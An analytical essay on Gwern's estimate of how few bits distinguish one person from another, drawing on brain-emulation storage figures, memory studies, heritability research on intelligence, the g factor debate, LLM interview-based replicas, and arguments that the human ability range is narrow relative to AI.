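# Gwern's "How Complex Are Individual Differences?" and What It Implies for Intelligence

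## The essay's question and its count of the bits in a person

*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* is an online essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer on psychology, statistics, genetics and artificial intelligence. Gwern asks how much information it would take to turn a generic human brain into one particular person, and argues that it would take surprisingly little. The essay discusses the causes of traits such as intelligence only as part of the evidence. Gwern's *'psychology' directory* lists the piece under 2010. Gwern added to it for about a decade, citing studies from as late as 2020, but never finished it. The main text ends with a to-do list that includes the psychologist David Wechsler on the range of human variation and the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin on why siblings differ.

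Gwern poses a thought experiment in which engineers have encoded an average human brain on a computer, where it runs as an "upload". (Gwern assumes patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does.) Gwern asks whether turning that average brain into a specific person would take as many bits again, and answers that it would take far fewer.

How much people differ matters for two practical problems, how to upload people and how to survive death. If people differ by little, engineers could map a single brain in full detail and use coarser measurements for everyone else. They could also train that generic brain into a specialist instead of finding a specialist to scan. One approach to surviving death is cryonics, which preserves a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. It is expensive, and Gwern thinks it highly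 unlikely to work. If the individual part of a person is small, diaries might fill the gaps in a badly preserved brain. It might even be possible to make a beta upload, which reconstructs a person from records such as writings, test scores and a genome, without a brain scan.

### Bits, programs and edits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart, so two bits distinguish four and ten bits distinguish 1,024, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin explains in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*. Eight bits make a byte.

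The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

Gwern's question needs a variant of this. A novel of 600,000 characters contains roughly 600,000 bits, because English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit. If the publisher issues a second edition with 40 misprints corrected, anyone who owns the first edition needs only the list of corrections. Each correction takes about 20 bits for the position and 5 for the new letter, so the whole list takes about 1,000 bits. Although the second edition is as complex as the first, describing it to someone who has the first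 takes about 600 times fewer bits.

Mathematicians write this second quantity as K(x | y), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of x given y. Here x is a person and y is the generic brain, and we can call the result the "difference description." It can never be much longer than a complete description of the person, because one could always ignore the generic brain and start from scratch. So any total for a whole person is also, roughly, an upper limit on the difference.

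Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, though. One can only give a description and so show that the complexity is no higher than that description's length. Most of the numbers Gwern collects are instead rates in the sense of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, which are averages over many possible messages. The review *Information Theory and Cognition* warns that Shannon's theory concerns ensembles of messages, while the study of thought usually concerns a particular one, and that Shannon was uneasy about loose borrowing of his ideas. The estimates below are stand-ins for the difference description and are good to an order of magnitude at best.

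### Counting synapses

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), known as the Roadmap, estimates the storage an upload would need at successive levels of detail. A crude map of the connections between brain regions takes 30 megabytes, and a record of every molecule takes more than 10^14 terabytes. Gwern thinks the level most likely to matter is the spiking neural network, which represents individual neurons and the synapses that connect them. At that level, the Roadmap assumes 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. Each synapse takes 8 bytes, four to record where it leads and four for its current state, for a total of 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

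If a person really amounts to 8,000 terabytes, beta uploads are hopeless. Gwern calculates that someone who typed 100 words a minute through every waking hour of an 80-year life would produce about 22 gigabytes of text, less than 1/300,000 of that total.

Later work leaves the 8,000 terabytes plausible but uncertain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the human brain at 86 billion neurons and between 100 and 1,000 trillion synapses, so the Roadmap's 10^15 is at the top of that range. They call the hardware requirements radically uncertain, because nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation must include. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, allows 1 to 100 kilobytes for a fairly simple model neuron, or 86 to 8,600 terabytes for 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the raw images from a synapse-level scan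 of one human brain to fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a few hundred thousand times the Roadmap figure, but most of what those images record is of no use for distinguishing one mind from another.

The same complaint applies, less severely, to the synapse count. It measures storage capacity, which can far exceed the amount of information stored, as when a terabyte disk holds one short letter.

### Counting memories

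The alternative is to test how much people retain. The psychologist Thomas Landauer did this in a 1986 study, the one Gwern relies on most. Landauer estimated how fast information enters long-term memory and multiplied that rate by the length of a lifetime. When reading, people took in 180 words a minute and retained about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits a second. When recognising pictures, they retained 2.3 bits a second. If people kept up these rates through the waking hours of 70 years and forgot nothing, they would retain 1.8 billion bits at the reading rate and 3.4 billion at the picture rate.

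Landauer also made an estimate that accounts for forgetting. If information arrives at r bits a second and each stored bit has a chance λ of being lost each second, then after t seconds memory holds (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) bits. With r = 2 and λ = 10^−9, memory levels off at 2 billion bits. Seventy years of waking life, about 1.5 billion seconds, fills roughly three-quarters of that, and Landauer's own figure is 1.4 billion bits. A lifetime's memory therefore comes to between 175 and 250 megabytes. A separate estimate from word knowledge gave half a billion bits.

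Gwern adds two more counts. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that everything a speaker knows about a language fits in about 1.5 megabytes. Word meanings take up nearly all of it, at 12 million bits, while the sounds of the language take 750 bits. The figure for meanings is a very rough best guess, within a range from half a million to 40 million bits.

The other count is based on flashcards. Piotr Wozniak, who develops software for spaced repetition (reviewing cards at growing intervals), found that each minute of daily review adds 200 to 300 permanently remembered items a year. Ten minutes a day for 80 years therefore yields at most 240,000 items, or 240 megabytes at a kilobyte each. This total is close to Landauer's only by coincidence. A kilobyte can encode about a thousand words of English, far more than one card needs, so the true content must be much smaller.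 But ten minutes a day is an arbitrary figure, and the facts a person drills are a small part of what that person knows.

The structural count of 8,000 terabytes is about 30 million times the functional count of 250 megabytes. Almost all of Gwern's argument from storage depends on how one interprets that gap.

### Checking the sums

Several of the smaller calculations in the essay contain slips.

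| Calculation | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of nonstop typing (22.4 GB), in terabytes | 0.22 TB | 0.022 TB |
| Digit span: 3.32 bits a second for 80 years | 8.3 GB | about 1 GB |
| Reading: 40 bits a second, an hour a day for 80 years | 70 MB | about 530 MB |
| Message stored in recognition of 10,000 pictures | 5.8 kilobits | about 2.8 kilobits |

The digit-span figure comes from a test of how many random digits a person can hold in mind, and Gwern has labelled gigabits as gigabytes. In the reading figure, Gwern seems to have made the opposite mistake and divided by eight twice.

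Gwern's figure for picture memory builds on an experiment in which Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 photographs over five days and later found that they could pick out the ones they had seen with 83% accuracy. Gwern asks how long a message someone could hide in such a memory at 80% accuracy. The standard formula for a channel that flips one bit in five gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits per picture, about half of Gwern's figure. Both figures measure only the message that could be hidden in a viewer's sense of which pictures are familiar. The viewer may have stored a good deal more about the photographs themselves.

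These corrections neither support the large estimate nor refute the small one. Three of the four make the human total smaller, or make diaries fall even further short of the Roadmap's 8,000 terabytes. Only the reading correction goes against Gwern, and 530 megabytes is still 15 million times smaller than the Roadmap's figure. It also counts all the text a person reads, and by Landauer's measurements a reader retains about a twentieth of that.

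An estimate that starts from different data is a better check. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how fast people take in or act on information. Most are near 10 bits a second, whereas the senses deliver about a billion. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, at about one bit each. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for 5.5 seconds, and taking in which of about 2^65 arrangements it is in during that time works out at 12 bits a second. People who memorise a shuffled pack of cards take in 18 bits a second.

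Zheng and Meister then estimate how much information could ever get into a brain. At 10 bits a second, day and night for a hundred years, experience supplies less than 4 gigabytes. The whole genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes, for a total of under 5. They put the capacity of the synapses at 50 terabytes, based on 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each, which is ten thousand times as much.

That is a far smaller gap than 30 million, and the two figures behind it changed for different reasons. Zheng and Meister's 5 gigabytes is an upper limit on what a person takes in, whereas Landauer tried to estimate what a person retains. Their 50 terabytes assumes a tenth as many synapses as the Roadmap and counts only the strength of each one, not which cells it joins. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes another 36 bits, so a full wiring list would take about 500 terabytes, and 50 terabytes is not the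 upper bound they say it is. Still, two quite different methods both put a person's lifetime learning somewhere between a few hundred megabytes and a few gigabytes, and the brain's capacity at thousands of times more.

### What the spare capacity is for

Gwern's explanation is redundancy. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes remove or disconnect an entire half of the brain (hemispherectomy), and patients typically recover well. Old people lose brain tissue for decades and remain recognisably themselves until dementia is far advanced. Some people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the skull, live fairly ordinary lives with brain volumes reportedly as low as a tenth of normal. Gwern cautions that the loss in hydrocephalus is mainly of the wiring between cells, that nobody knows how many neurons are lost too, and that the stories of high IQ in such patients are untrustworthy.

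Artificial neural networks also start with far more adjustable numbers than the finished skill requires. Engineers shrink them after training, by a factor of about 170 in the most extreme cases Gwern cites. The extra numbers seem to make learning easier, since a larger network has more ways to reach a good solution. Brains may be oversized for the same reason. In 1986, Landauer similarly suggested looking for models in which "marvels are produced by profligate use of capacity".

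This argument shows that the synapse count overstates the number of bits in a person, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Losing half a brain accounts for a factor of two, and the worst hydrocephalus cases for a factor of ten. Multiplying that ten by the best network compression gives 1,700, which leaves a factor of nearly 20,000 unexplained. Recovery after surgery is also ambiguous evidence, because it goes best when the damage is slow or comes early in life. A child who relearns a skill with the remaining hemisphere shows that the brain can rebuild the skill, not that it had a spare copy all along.

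Zheng and Meister doubt that brains keep spare copies of neurons. Many cell types in the fruit fly exist as a single pair, one on each side. In the primate retina, one neuron of each type covers each point of the visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can permanently blind part of that field. They accept that the brain may store memories wastefully, spreading a little information over a great many synapses. This redundancy fits Gwern's case better than duplicate neurons do.

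### Learning that no memory test reaches

The main weakness of the functional counts is that they include only what people can recall, recognise or deliberately act on. They leave out much else that a brain learns, such as how to see, keep balance or bow a violin.

Gwern's reply for perception draws on an argument from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A brain has about 10^14 synapses and lives for about 10^9 seconds, so it must set about 100,000 synapses for every second of life. Only sensory input carries enough information to do that. Much of the brain must therefore go into a general model of the world, and since people live in much the same world (they even fall for the same optical illusions), the model should be much the same in everyone. It therefore adds nothing to a description of how one person differs from another.

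Zheng and Meister go further and argue that unconscious visual learning involves hardly any information. Their example is an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Narrowing the possible angles from 180 degrees to 40 provides log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The calculation is right, but the example favours their argument because the same lesson applies at every point in the visual field, which isn't true of learning the faces of one's family or the fingering of a sonata. For those, Zheng and Meister can say only that nobody has proposed a convincing way for much information to be absorbed unnoticed.

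Artificial networks give a rough idea of how much storage skills might need. Gwern cites Eric Drexler's observation that vision models of around 500 megabytes matched people on many tasks by 2019, and puts AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, at about 300 megabytes. Vision occupies perhaps a fifth of the brain, so at the same density a whole brain would need about 2.5 gigabytes. Gwern concedes that the comparison may mislead, because the networks may be far more efficient than neurons or the benchmarks may test only a small part of human vision. If the comparison holds, counting skills could multiply Landauer's total by about ten, while reaching the Roadmap's number would require multiplying it by millions.

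The 10-bit rate also depends on deciding beforehand what counts. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. For a typist, it includes which key is pressed but not how hard. This makes sense for measuring typing but works less well for copying a person, whose friends might recognize them by the touch, gait or tone of voice that the measure excludes as noise.

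Zheng and Meister allow two routes by which information enters a brain, genes and the senses. Chance during development is a third, and it is harder to deal with. Zanichelli and colleagues note that genetically identical fruit flies differ in stable ways, with some preferring to turn left and others right for days on end. Random wiring, like a record of coin tosses, has no short description. If the exact wiring matters to who someone is, the length of the difference description rises back towards the synapse count, however little that person ever learned, but if only a slight bias to the left matters, a few bits are enough. Gwern leans towards the second view, though the evidence so far does not settle the question.

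Zanichelli and colleagues disagree with Gwern about beta uploads, and give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. They argue that the model may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Gwern's own figures support their point about quantity, since ten minutes of diary a day for 60 years comes to under 2 megabytes, about 1% of Landauer's total. Gwern argues that the missing 99% matters less than it seems, because people lose nearly all memory of their first three or four years without ceasing to be themselves, and any effects of forgotten events still show in their behaviour. This is reasonable for forgotten events, but it doesn't address events that the person remembers and never wrote down.

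A small total for one person only sets an upper limit on the difference between two people. The real difference could be well below that limit, since two English speakers share most of the 1.5 megabytes of language. The limit itself could also be too low, if skills and chance wiring count for more than Gwern supposes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits emulation into learning the rules by which neurons compute and reading out the state of one particular brain. The first job might need doing only once. Gwern hopes the second will take little work, but testing that directly would require comparing the wiring of several brains. Zanichelli and colleagues list variation in wiring between brains as unquantified even in mice. In humans, the largest piece of brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

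## How far genes and a few traits predict a person

The last method in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* relies only on behaviour, not on what is inside the brain. Gwern borrows the idea from the Turing test, in which a judge who sees only written answers tries to tell a machine from a human. Gwern argues that if a small model can predict or mimic what someone does reasonably well, the size of that model is the person's real complexity.

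Gwern now wants only an approximate copy, one that works "reasonably well", and this can be far shorter than an exact difference description. An exact description would need a correction for every choice that the small model got wrong, however trivial. But a model that predicts part of what a person does limits the complexity of that part only, so we need to know how much a small file predicts and whether the rest matters.

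### What a genome predicts

Gwern's first candidate for the small file is the genome. It has about 3 billion letters, nearly all of them the same in everyone. Compared with a reference genome, one person has about 5 million small variants and 2,500 larger ones, and Gwern thinks a clever encoding could shrink the list to a few megabytes. The physicist Stephen Hsu gives much the same figure in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014). Cheap tests read only the common variants, at about 500,000 sites with three possible values each. Gwern puts that at under a megabyte, and at log2(3), or 1.58 bits per site, it comes to about 100 kilobytes.

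These small files are associated with large differences between people. Gwern cites a 2015 review by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, who averaged twin studies of thousands of traits and found a heritability of about 50%. Common genetic variants alone account for about 15%, by Gwern's figures.

*Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young 2019) defines heritability as the fraction of the variation in a trait, within a population, that is due to genetic inheritance. It describes a population, so a heritability of 50% doesn't mean that half of anyone's intelligence comes from their genes. It also depends on how much people's surroundings differ. Hsu notes that estimates can be much smaller in studies that include people who grew up with poverty, malnutrition or little schooling. A highly heritable trait can still change. Height is one of the most heritable human traits, yet Europeans grew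 almost two standard deviations taller in about a century. Raw scores on some intelligence tests rose by a similar amount, a rise psychologists call the Flynn effect.

Heritability also doesn't measure how well anyone can predict a trait from a genome today, because that requires knowing what each variant does. Deary, Harris and colleagues (2026) say in *Those Evenings of the Brain* that DNA scores predict 3–4% of the variance in intelligence, or sometimes a bit more.

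We can convert such percentages into bits. A predictor that accounts for a share R² of the variance in a normally distributed trait gives ½ log2(1/(1 − R²)) bits about that trait. A share of 4% gives 0.03 bits. Even 50% gives only half a bit, which would cut the typical error in guessing a stranger's IQ from 15 points to 10.6. The genome is useful to Gwern mainly because the same file bears on thousands of traits.

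### The dispute over intelligence

Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. If the identical pairs are more alike, genes are the likely reason, as long as their surroundings aren't more alike too. Twin and sibling studies put the heritability of general intelligence at about 60% to 80%, according to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026). Heritability rises with age, from 20% in infancy to 40% in childhood and 60% in adulthood, according to *Beyond General Intelligence* (Stewart-Williams, 2025).

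Estimates from DNA are lower. Van den Berg and colleagues ran the largest genetic study of intelligence so far, with 490,700 people, and found 620 independent signals from common variants. All common variants together accounted for 16–23% of the variance, depending on how the researchers combined the test scores.

Some of that could reflect upbringing or ancestry, which differ between families along with genes. Comparisons within a family are less affected by either, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child inherits. Van den Berg and colleagues got 21% this way, with a wide margin of error, and cite an earlier, more precise estimate of 19%. Such agreement is one reason Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, are confident that the variants partly cause the differences.

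Including rare variants accounts for more of the heritability. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the full genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They estimated the heritability of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) at 33%. Comparing relatives in the same study gave 41%, but the difference could be due to chance. Across 34 traits, the genomes accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated by comparing relatives.

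The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that partisans on both sides think this study settled the argument. One side can say that the "missing" heritability has been found, since the genomes account for most of the resemblance between relatives. The geneticist Sasha Gusev draws the opposite conclusion in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. He compares the British result with results from two family-based methods, one applied in Iceland and the other to customers of the testing company 23andMe. All three give an average heritability of about 30% across traits, against 50–60% from twins, so Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability by about a factor of two. Extremely rare variants can't explain the gap, because 760 million of them added only about 0.1%. The psychologist Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability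 Revisited*, agrees that the twin estimates were almost certainly too high, but doubts that there is one true figure.

Gusev's argument is less secure for intelligence than for the average trait, because neither family-based study in the comparison measured intelligence. Two sibling studies of educational attainment gave heritability estimates of 8% and −10%, each with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Those results count against high heritability for educational attainment, but that isn't the same trait as intelligence. A more direct concern is that geography may inflate the whole-genome estimates for education and fluid intelligence. These were between 48% and 61% before any correction, and fell to 32–34% after Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for ancestry and birthplace. Gusev says nobody knows whether this adjustment corrects too little or too much.

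The DNA estimates may also be too low. The UK Biobank test has only 13 or 14 questions, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at about 0.6. Random error in a test lowers the estimate of genetic influence. Dividing 33% by 0.6 to correct for this gives 55%, not far below the twin range. The correction is rough, since some of the change between sittings may be real, but the poor test probably explains a good part of the gap between the DNA and twin estimates. Twin researchers can also cite adoption data. In the figures Hsu collects, the IQs of unrelated children raised together correlate at only 0.05, while those of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, though the twin figure comes from just 87 pairs.

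*Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* includes an argument against the suggestion that genes act differently in different surroundings, an effect that twin studies would count as genetic. If they did, cousins' resemblance should drop faster than their shared DNA, because cousins grow up in different homes. But it seems to fall in proportion to their shared DNA.

A low heritability would be a nuisance for Gwern because the genome file would stay the same size while more of the information about a person would have to come from other records. The difference is modest in bits, though. A perfect reading of the genome would give 0.3 bits about someone's intelligence if heritability is 33%, and 1.2 bits if it is 80%.

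### Many causes, one number

A trait can have thousands of genetic causes and still be simple to describe. Deary and colleagues cite a study that found 12,111 common variants that affect height, but height is only one dimension, and recording someone's height to the nearest centimetre takes about five bits.

Suppose that 10,000 independent variants affect intelligence equally, and that the favourable version of each makes up half the copies in the population. Everyone has two copies of each, so a person can have from 0 to 20,000 favourable copies, with an average of 10,000. The SD is √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 71 copies. Someone with an IQ of 130, two SDs above average, has about 10,141 favourable copies. Only the total affects intelligence, and it takes about 8 bits to give, compared with 15,000 bits to list what this person has at every site.

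The best possible genome, with all 20,000 favourable copies, is 10,000/71, or about 141, SDs above the mean. With N variants, it is √(2N) SDs above. Hsu popularised this kind of argument, using a simpler formula that gives about 100 SDs. His estimate of 10,000 variants was shaky because it relied on a signal smaller than the statistical noise. But he concludes that some possible genomes would surpass the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann surpassed an ordinary person. His best evidence that selection can shift a trait that far comes from maize. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content, the high and low strains were 32 of the original SDs apart.

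We shouldn't take the 141 literally, because it assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up however many a person has. Hsu argues that this is roughly true among living people because most of the variants are rare, so few people carry combinations that might interact. That reasoning works near today's average, though less well for variants at 50% frequency, as in the example. But a genome with every favourable version would consist almost entirely of combinations that nobody has ever had. The same calculation for height, with 12,111 equal variants and an SD of 7 centimetres, makes the tallest possible person 11 metres taller than average and gives the shortest a negative height. The maize supports a weaker claim, that selection can push a trait well past the range anyone has seen.

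### The general factor

Psychologists often reduce intelligence to one dimension too. Hsu describes giving many people a battery of tests and treating each person's scores as a point in a space with one dimension per test. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the cloud of points is longest in one direction. A person's position along that direction is their score on the general factor, g. Hsu regards g as a natural way to compress a list of scores into one number.

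The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), that this procedure would produce a general factor however the mind worked. If all the tests correlate positively with one another, algebra guarantees that one factor will correlate positively with every test. That factor will usually describe a large share of the variance too. When Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% on average, while g typically describes about a third on real intelligence tests.

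Shalizi then simulated a mind with no general ability, using a model the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in the 1910s. It had 2,766 independent abilities, and each of 11 tests drew on a few hundred of them. In the scores of 1,000 simulated people, one factor described 48% of the variance (the average across a thousand repeats was 29%), and a standard statistical check found nothing that the factor failed to explain. Shalizi admits that this simulated g fits too well, because real intelligence tests fail the same check. Heritability doesn't prove that g is real either. Height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, even though it is meaningless.

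Hsu's account of g suggests the reply that a summary can be useful whatever produced the correlations. Shalizi doesn't object to summaries, and teaches students to reduce ten measurements of cars to two factors, the first of which is roughly size. The algebra also doesn't explain why the tests correlate positively. Shalizi attributes this partly to how psychologists choose tests, but accepts that nearly any set of mental tests will show it. So g works as shorthand for Gwern's purpose, whether or not any single thing in the brain corresponds to it. But it leaves a lot out. A copy of someone that matched only their g would have the wrong strengths and weaknesses, which is why Stewart-Williams wants more attention paid to specific abilities such as spatial or verbal skill.

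### How many bits are in an IQ score

Gwern says an IQ score contains 1.42 bits. The figure comes from the formula for the entropy of a normal distribution, ½ ln(2πeσ²), with σ set to 1. But a natural logarithm gives an answer in nats, which are 1.44 bits each, so the correct figure is 2.05 bits.

Even that figure depends on using the SD as the unit. It is roughly the number of bits needed to record a score to the nearest SD. Recording it to the nearest IQ point takes another log2(15), or 3.9 bits, for a total of about 6. More decimal places would take still more bits without adding any information, because no test is that accurate.

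A better measure is how much information a score gives about a person's true score, the average they would get over many sittings. Hsu puts the reliability of good tests at 0.9 to 0.95. Using reliability as R² in the earlier formula gives about 1.7 bits for a test at 0.9 and 0.7 bits for the UK Biobank test, whose reliability is 0.6.

These corrections don't weaken Gwern's argument, which requires only that a kilobyte can hold many such measurements. Some can be estimated from ordinary records. Gwern cites a study in which a small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variance in measured IQ and 9–17% of the variance in the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use most. Gwern agrees that IQ and personality scores are nowhere near enough to preserve a person.

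### Replicas made from interviews

Language models now allow a much more direct test. A model trained on the writing of millions of people stands in for the generic brain, and a file about one person describes how that person differs from it.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. The researchers first released it as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and have since redone it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took personality tests, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, they repeated the tests, games and survey. The researchers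 gave the model information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would.

| Basis for predicting 150 survey questions | Correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% | 39% |
| Whole interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
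| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column uses the most common answer as its baseline because guessing it requires no knowledge of the individual. Researchers often divide a replica's accuracy by the person's own consistency instead, which makes a replica based on the whole interview look 87% accurate. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% by that measure.

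Still, this is good evidence for Gwern. The average transcript has 6,491 words, or about 6.5 kilobytes at 8 bits a word. A fifth of that, little more than a kilobyte, is enough to close two-fifths of the gap. The model wasn't looking up most of its answers, since the answer appears in the interviews for only about one question in ten.

Other replicas have done much worse. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked over 2,000 people more than 500 questions and built "digital twins" from the answers. It reported accuracy equal to 87% of people's own consistency. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then gave many of the same people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.746 for replicas given only 14 demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation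 between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 explains 4% of the variance, or 0.03 bits per answer.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of questions. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people talk about in a long interview, while Peng and colleagues deliberately tried unfamiliar topics. The model probably matters too. Park and colleagues checked whether their replicas were just generic Americans, a fault Peng and colleagues had found in theirs. Replicas given only demographic details matched a generic replica 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the real person 73% of the time and the generic replica 64% of the time. So a few kilobytes can capture something individual, but how much they capture depends heavily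 on the questions.

### Is the rest just noise?

Gwern argues that much of what nobody can predict about a person is noise, which answers the possible objection that this part is exactly what makes someone a person. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and averaging over many occasions removes much of this variation. Gwern asks how a fluctuation could be an important part of who someone is if it comes from nothing lasting in them and nothing in their surroundings. This seems right as far as it goes, since a copy of someone who wavers needs to waver about as often, but not necessarily on the same days.

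Participants in Park's study changed about 20% of their answers when retested within two weeks, while the best-informed replica in the table got 27% wrong. Some of the replica's errors reflect this noise in people's answers, but fewer than the 20% figure suggests. Imagine someone who says yes to a question 88% of the time. Two of their answers will match about 79% of the time, close to the rate in the study, but a replica that captured their leaning could always say yes and be right 88% of the time. On this simplified picture, noise accounts for only about 12 of the 27 percentage points of error, and the other 15 come from stable facts about the person that the replica missed.

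The economic games are a clearer problem for Gwern. People played very consistently, with a correlation of 0.90 between the first round and the retest. The replicas' choices correlated with theirs at only 0.45 to 0.50 when the model had interviews or survey answers, and at 0.56 when it had only demographic details, so the replicas missed something lasting about how these people behave. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing what they do when money is at stake.

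This work has not applied Gwern's Turing-test standard either. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues compared recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. They did not ask judges to tell a replica from the original, let alone judges who knew the person well.

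## The case that human minds span a narrow range and AI will pass them quickly

If people differ by so few bits, one might expect an AI that matches the least able person to overtake the most able soon afterwards. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* only hints at this, when Gwern writes that humans occupy "a small area of mind-space", in which even a chimpanzee is alien. Gwern makes the fuller argument in another essay, *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

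Gwern is replying to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argue that diminishing returns will hold AI back. Many important problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Planning the best route through twice as many towns can take far more than twice the computation, so even a much better computer may manage only slightly bigger problems. As Gwern reconstructs the argument, the sceptics then assume that slightly better problem-solving brings only slightly greater rewards. Gwern thinks human society refutes this. People barely differ in absolute terms, yet those differences have a lot to do with who gets rich, who turns to crime and who does important research. A machine only a little better than the best person might therefore achieve far more.

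### Three meanings of "narrow"

The human range could be narrow in three senses. First, it could take only a few bits of information to describe how one person differs from another. Second, the best and worst people could differ by a factor of only two or three on a physical scale, such as seconds or digits. Third, engineers could need little extra work to turn a machine that matches the worst people into one that beats the best. Gwern's counts of memories and genes concern only the first sense. To predict how soon AI will pass us, we need to know the amount of work in the third.

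Two systems can perform very differently even if the difference between them has a short description. Suppose engineers train two neural networks with the same program on the same text, but change one setting to make the second network a thousand times larger. Anyone who already has the program and the text needs only about ten bits (log2 of 1,000) to specify the change. Yet the larger network may write working software while the smaller one struggles to finish a paragraph, and training the larger one takes roughly a thousand times as much computation. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, so it can miss nearly all of that computation.

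A small ratio doesn't mean the gap is easy to close, either. Gwern mentions a route through 1,904,711 cities that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation. If the gap between a good mathematician and a great one is like that, it could be tiny on some scale and still take years to cross.

### One design for everyone

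The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes two drawings he used in lectures. The first is a line from "village idiot" to Einstein, the range we meet in everyday life. The second is a much longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and the two humans almost touching. Yudkowsky is measuring distance in brain design. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks".

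When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the second drawing in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished, because he reserved that end of the line for things like planet-sized computers. Yudkowsky admits that his examples come from science fiction and so prove nothing. If Hofstadter was thinking of Einstein's achievements, the two men may not have disagreed about any fact. The list of shared parts is also weak evidence, since chimpanzees have all three too.

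Yudkowsky makes a better argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Complicated biological machinery needs many genes working together. Suppose an organ needs six genes, each present independently in 10% of the population. Only one person in a million has all six, and most of that person's children will lose some of them. Natural selection can hardly favour a gene that does nothing for almost everyone who carries it. So evolution has to build the organ one gene at a time, and each gene must become nearly universal before the next one that depends on it can spread. Even if 90% of people had each gene, only 53% would have all six. Yudkowsky says one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Likewise, Einstein may have had a dozen small advantages, but he can't have had a mental organ that other people lack.

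The psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had set out the same argument at length in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They wanted to reconcile a universal human nature with the discovery that everyone is genetically unique. They argue that sex reshuffles genes in every generation and would break up any complex machinery that only some people had, so genetic differences between minds are mostly differences of quantity in parts that everyone shares. They think most of these differences serve no purpose. Some are the effects of random mutations, and others are side effects of an arms race with parasites, which favours people with unusual biochemistry. This fits the view that intelligence is the sum of thousands of tiny genetic effects.

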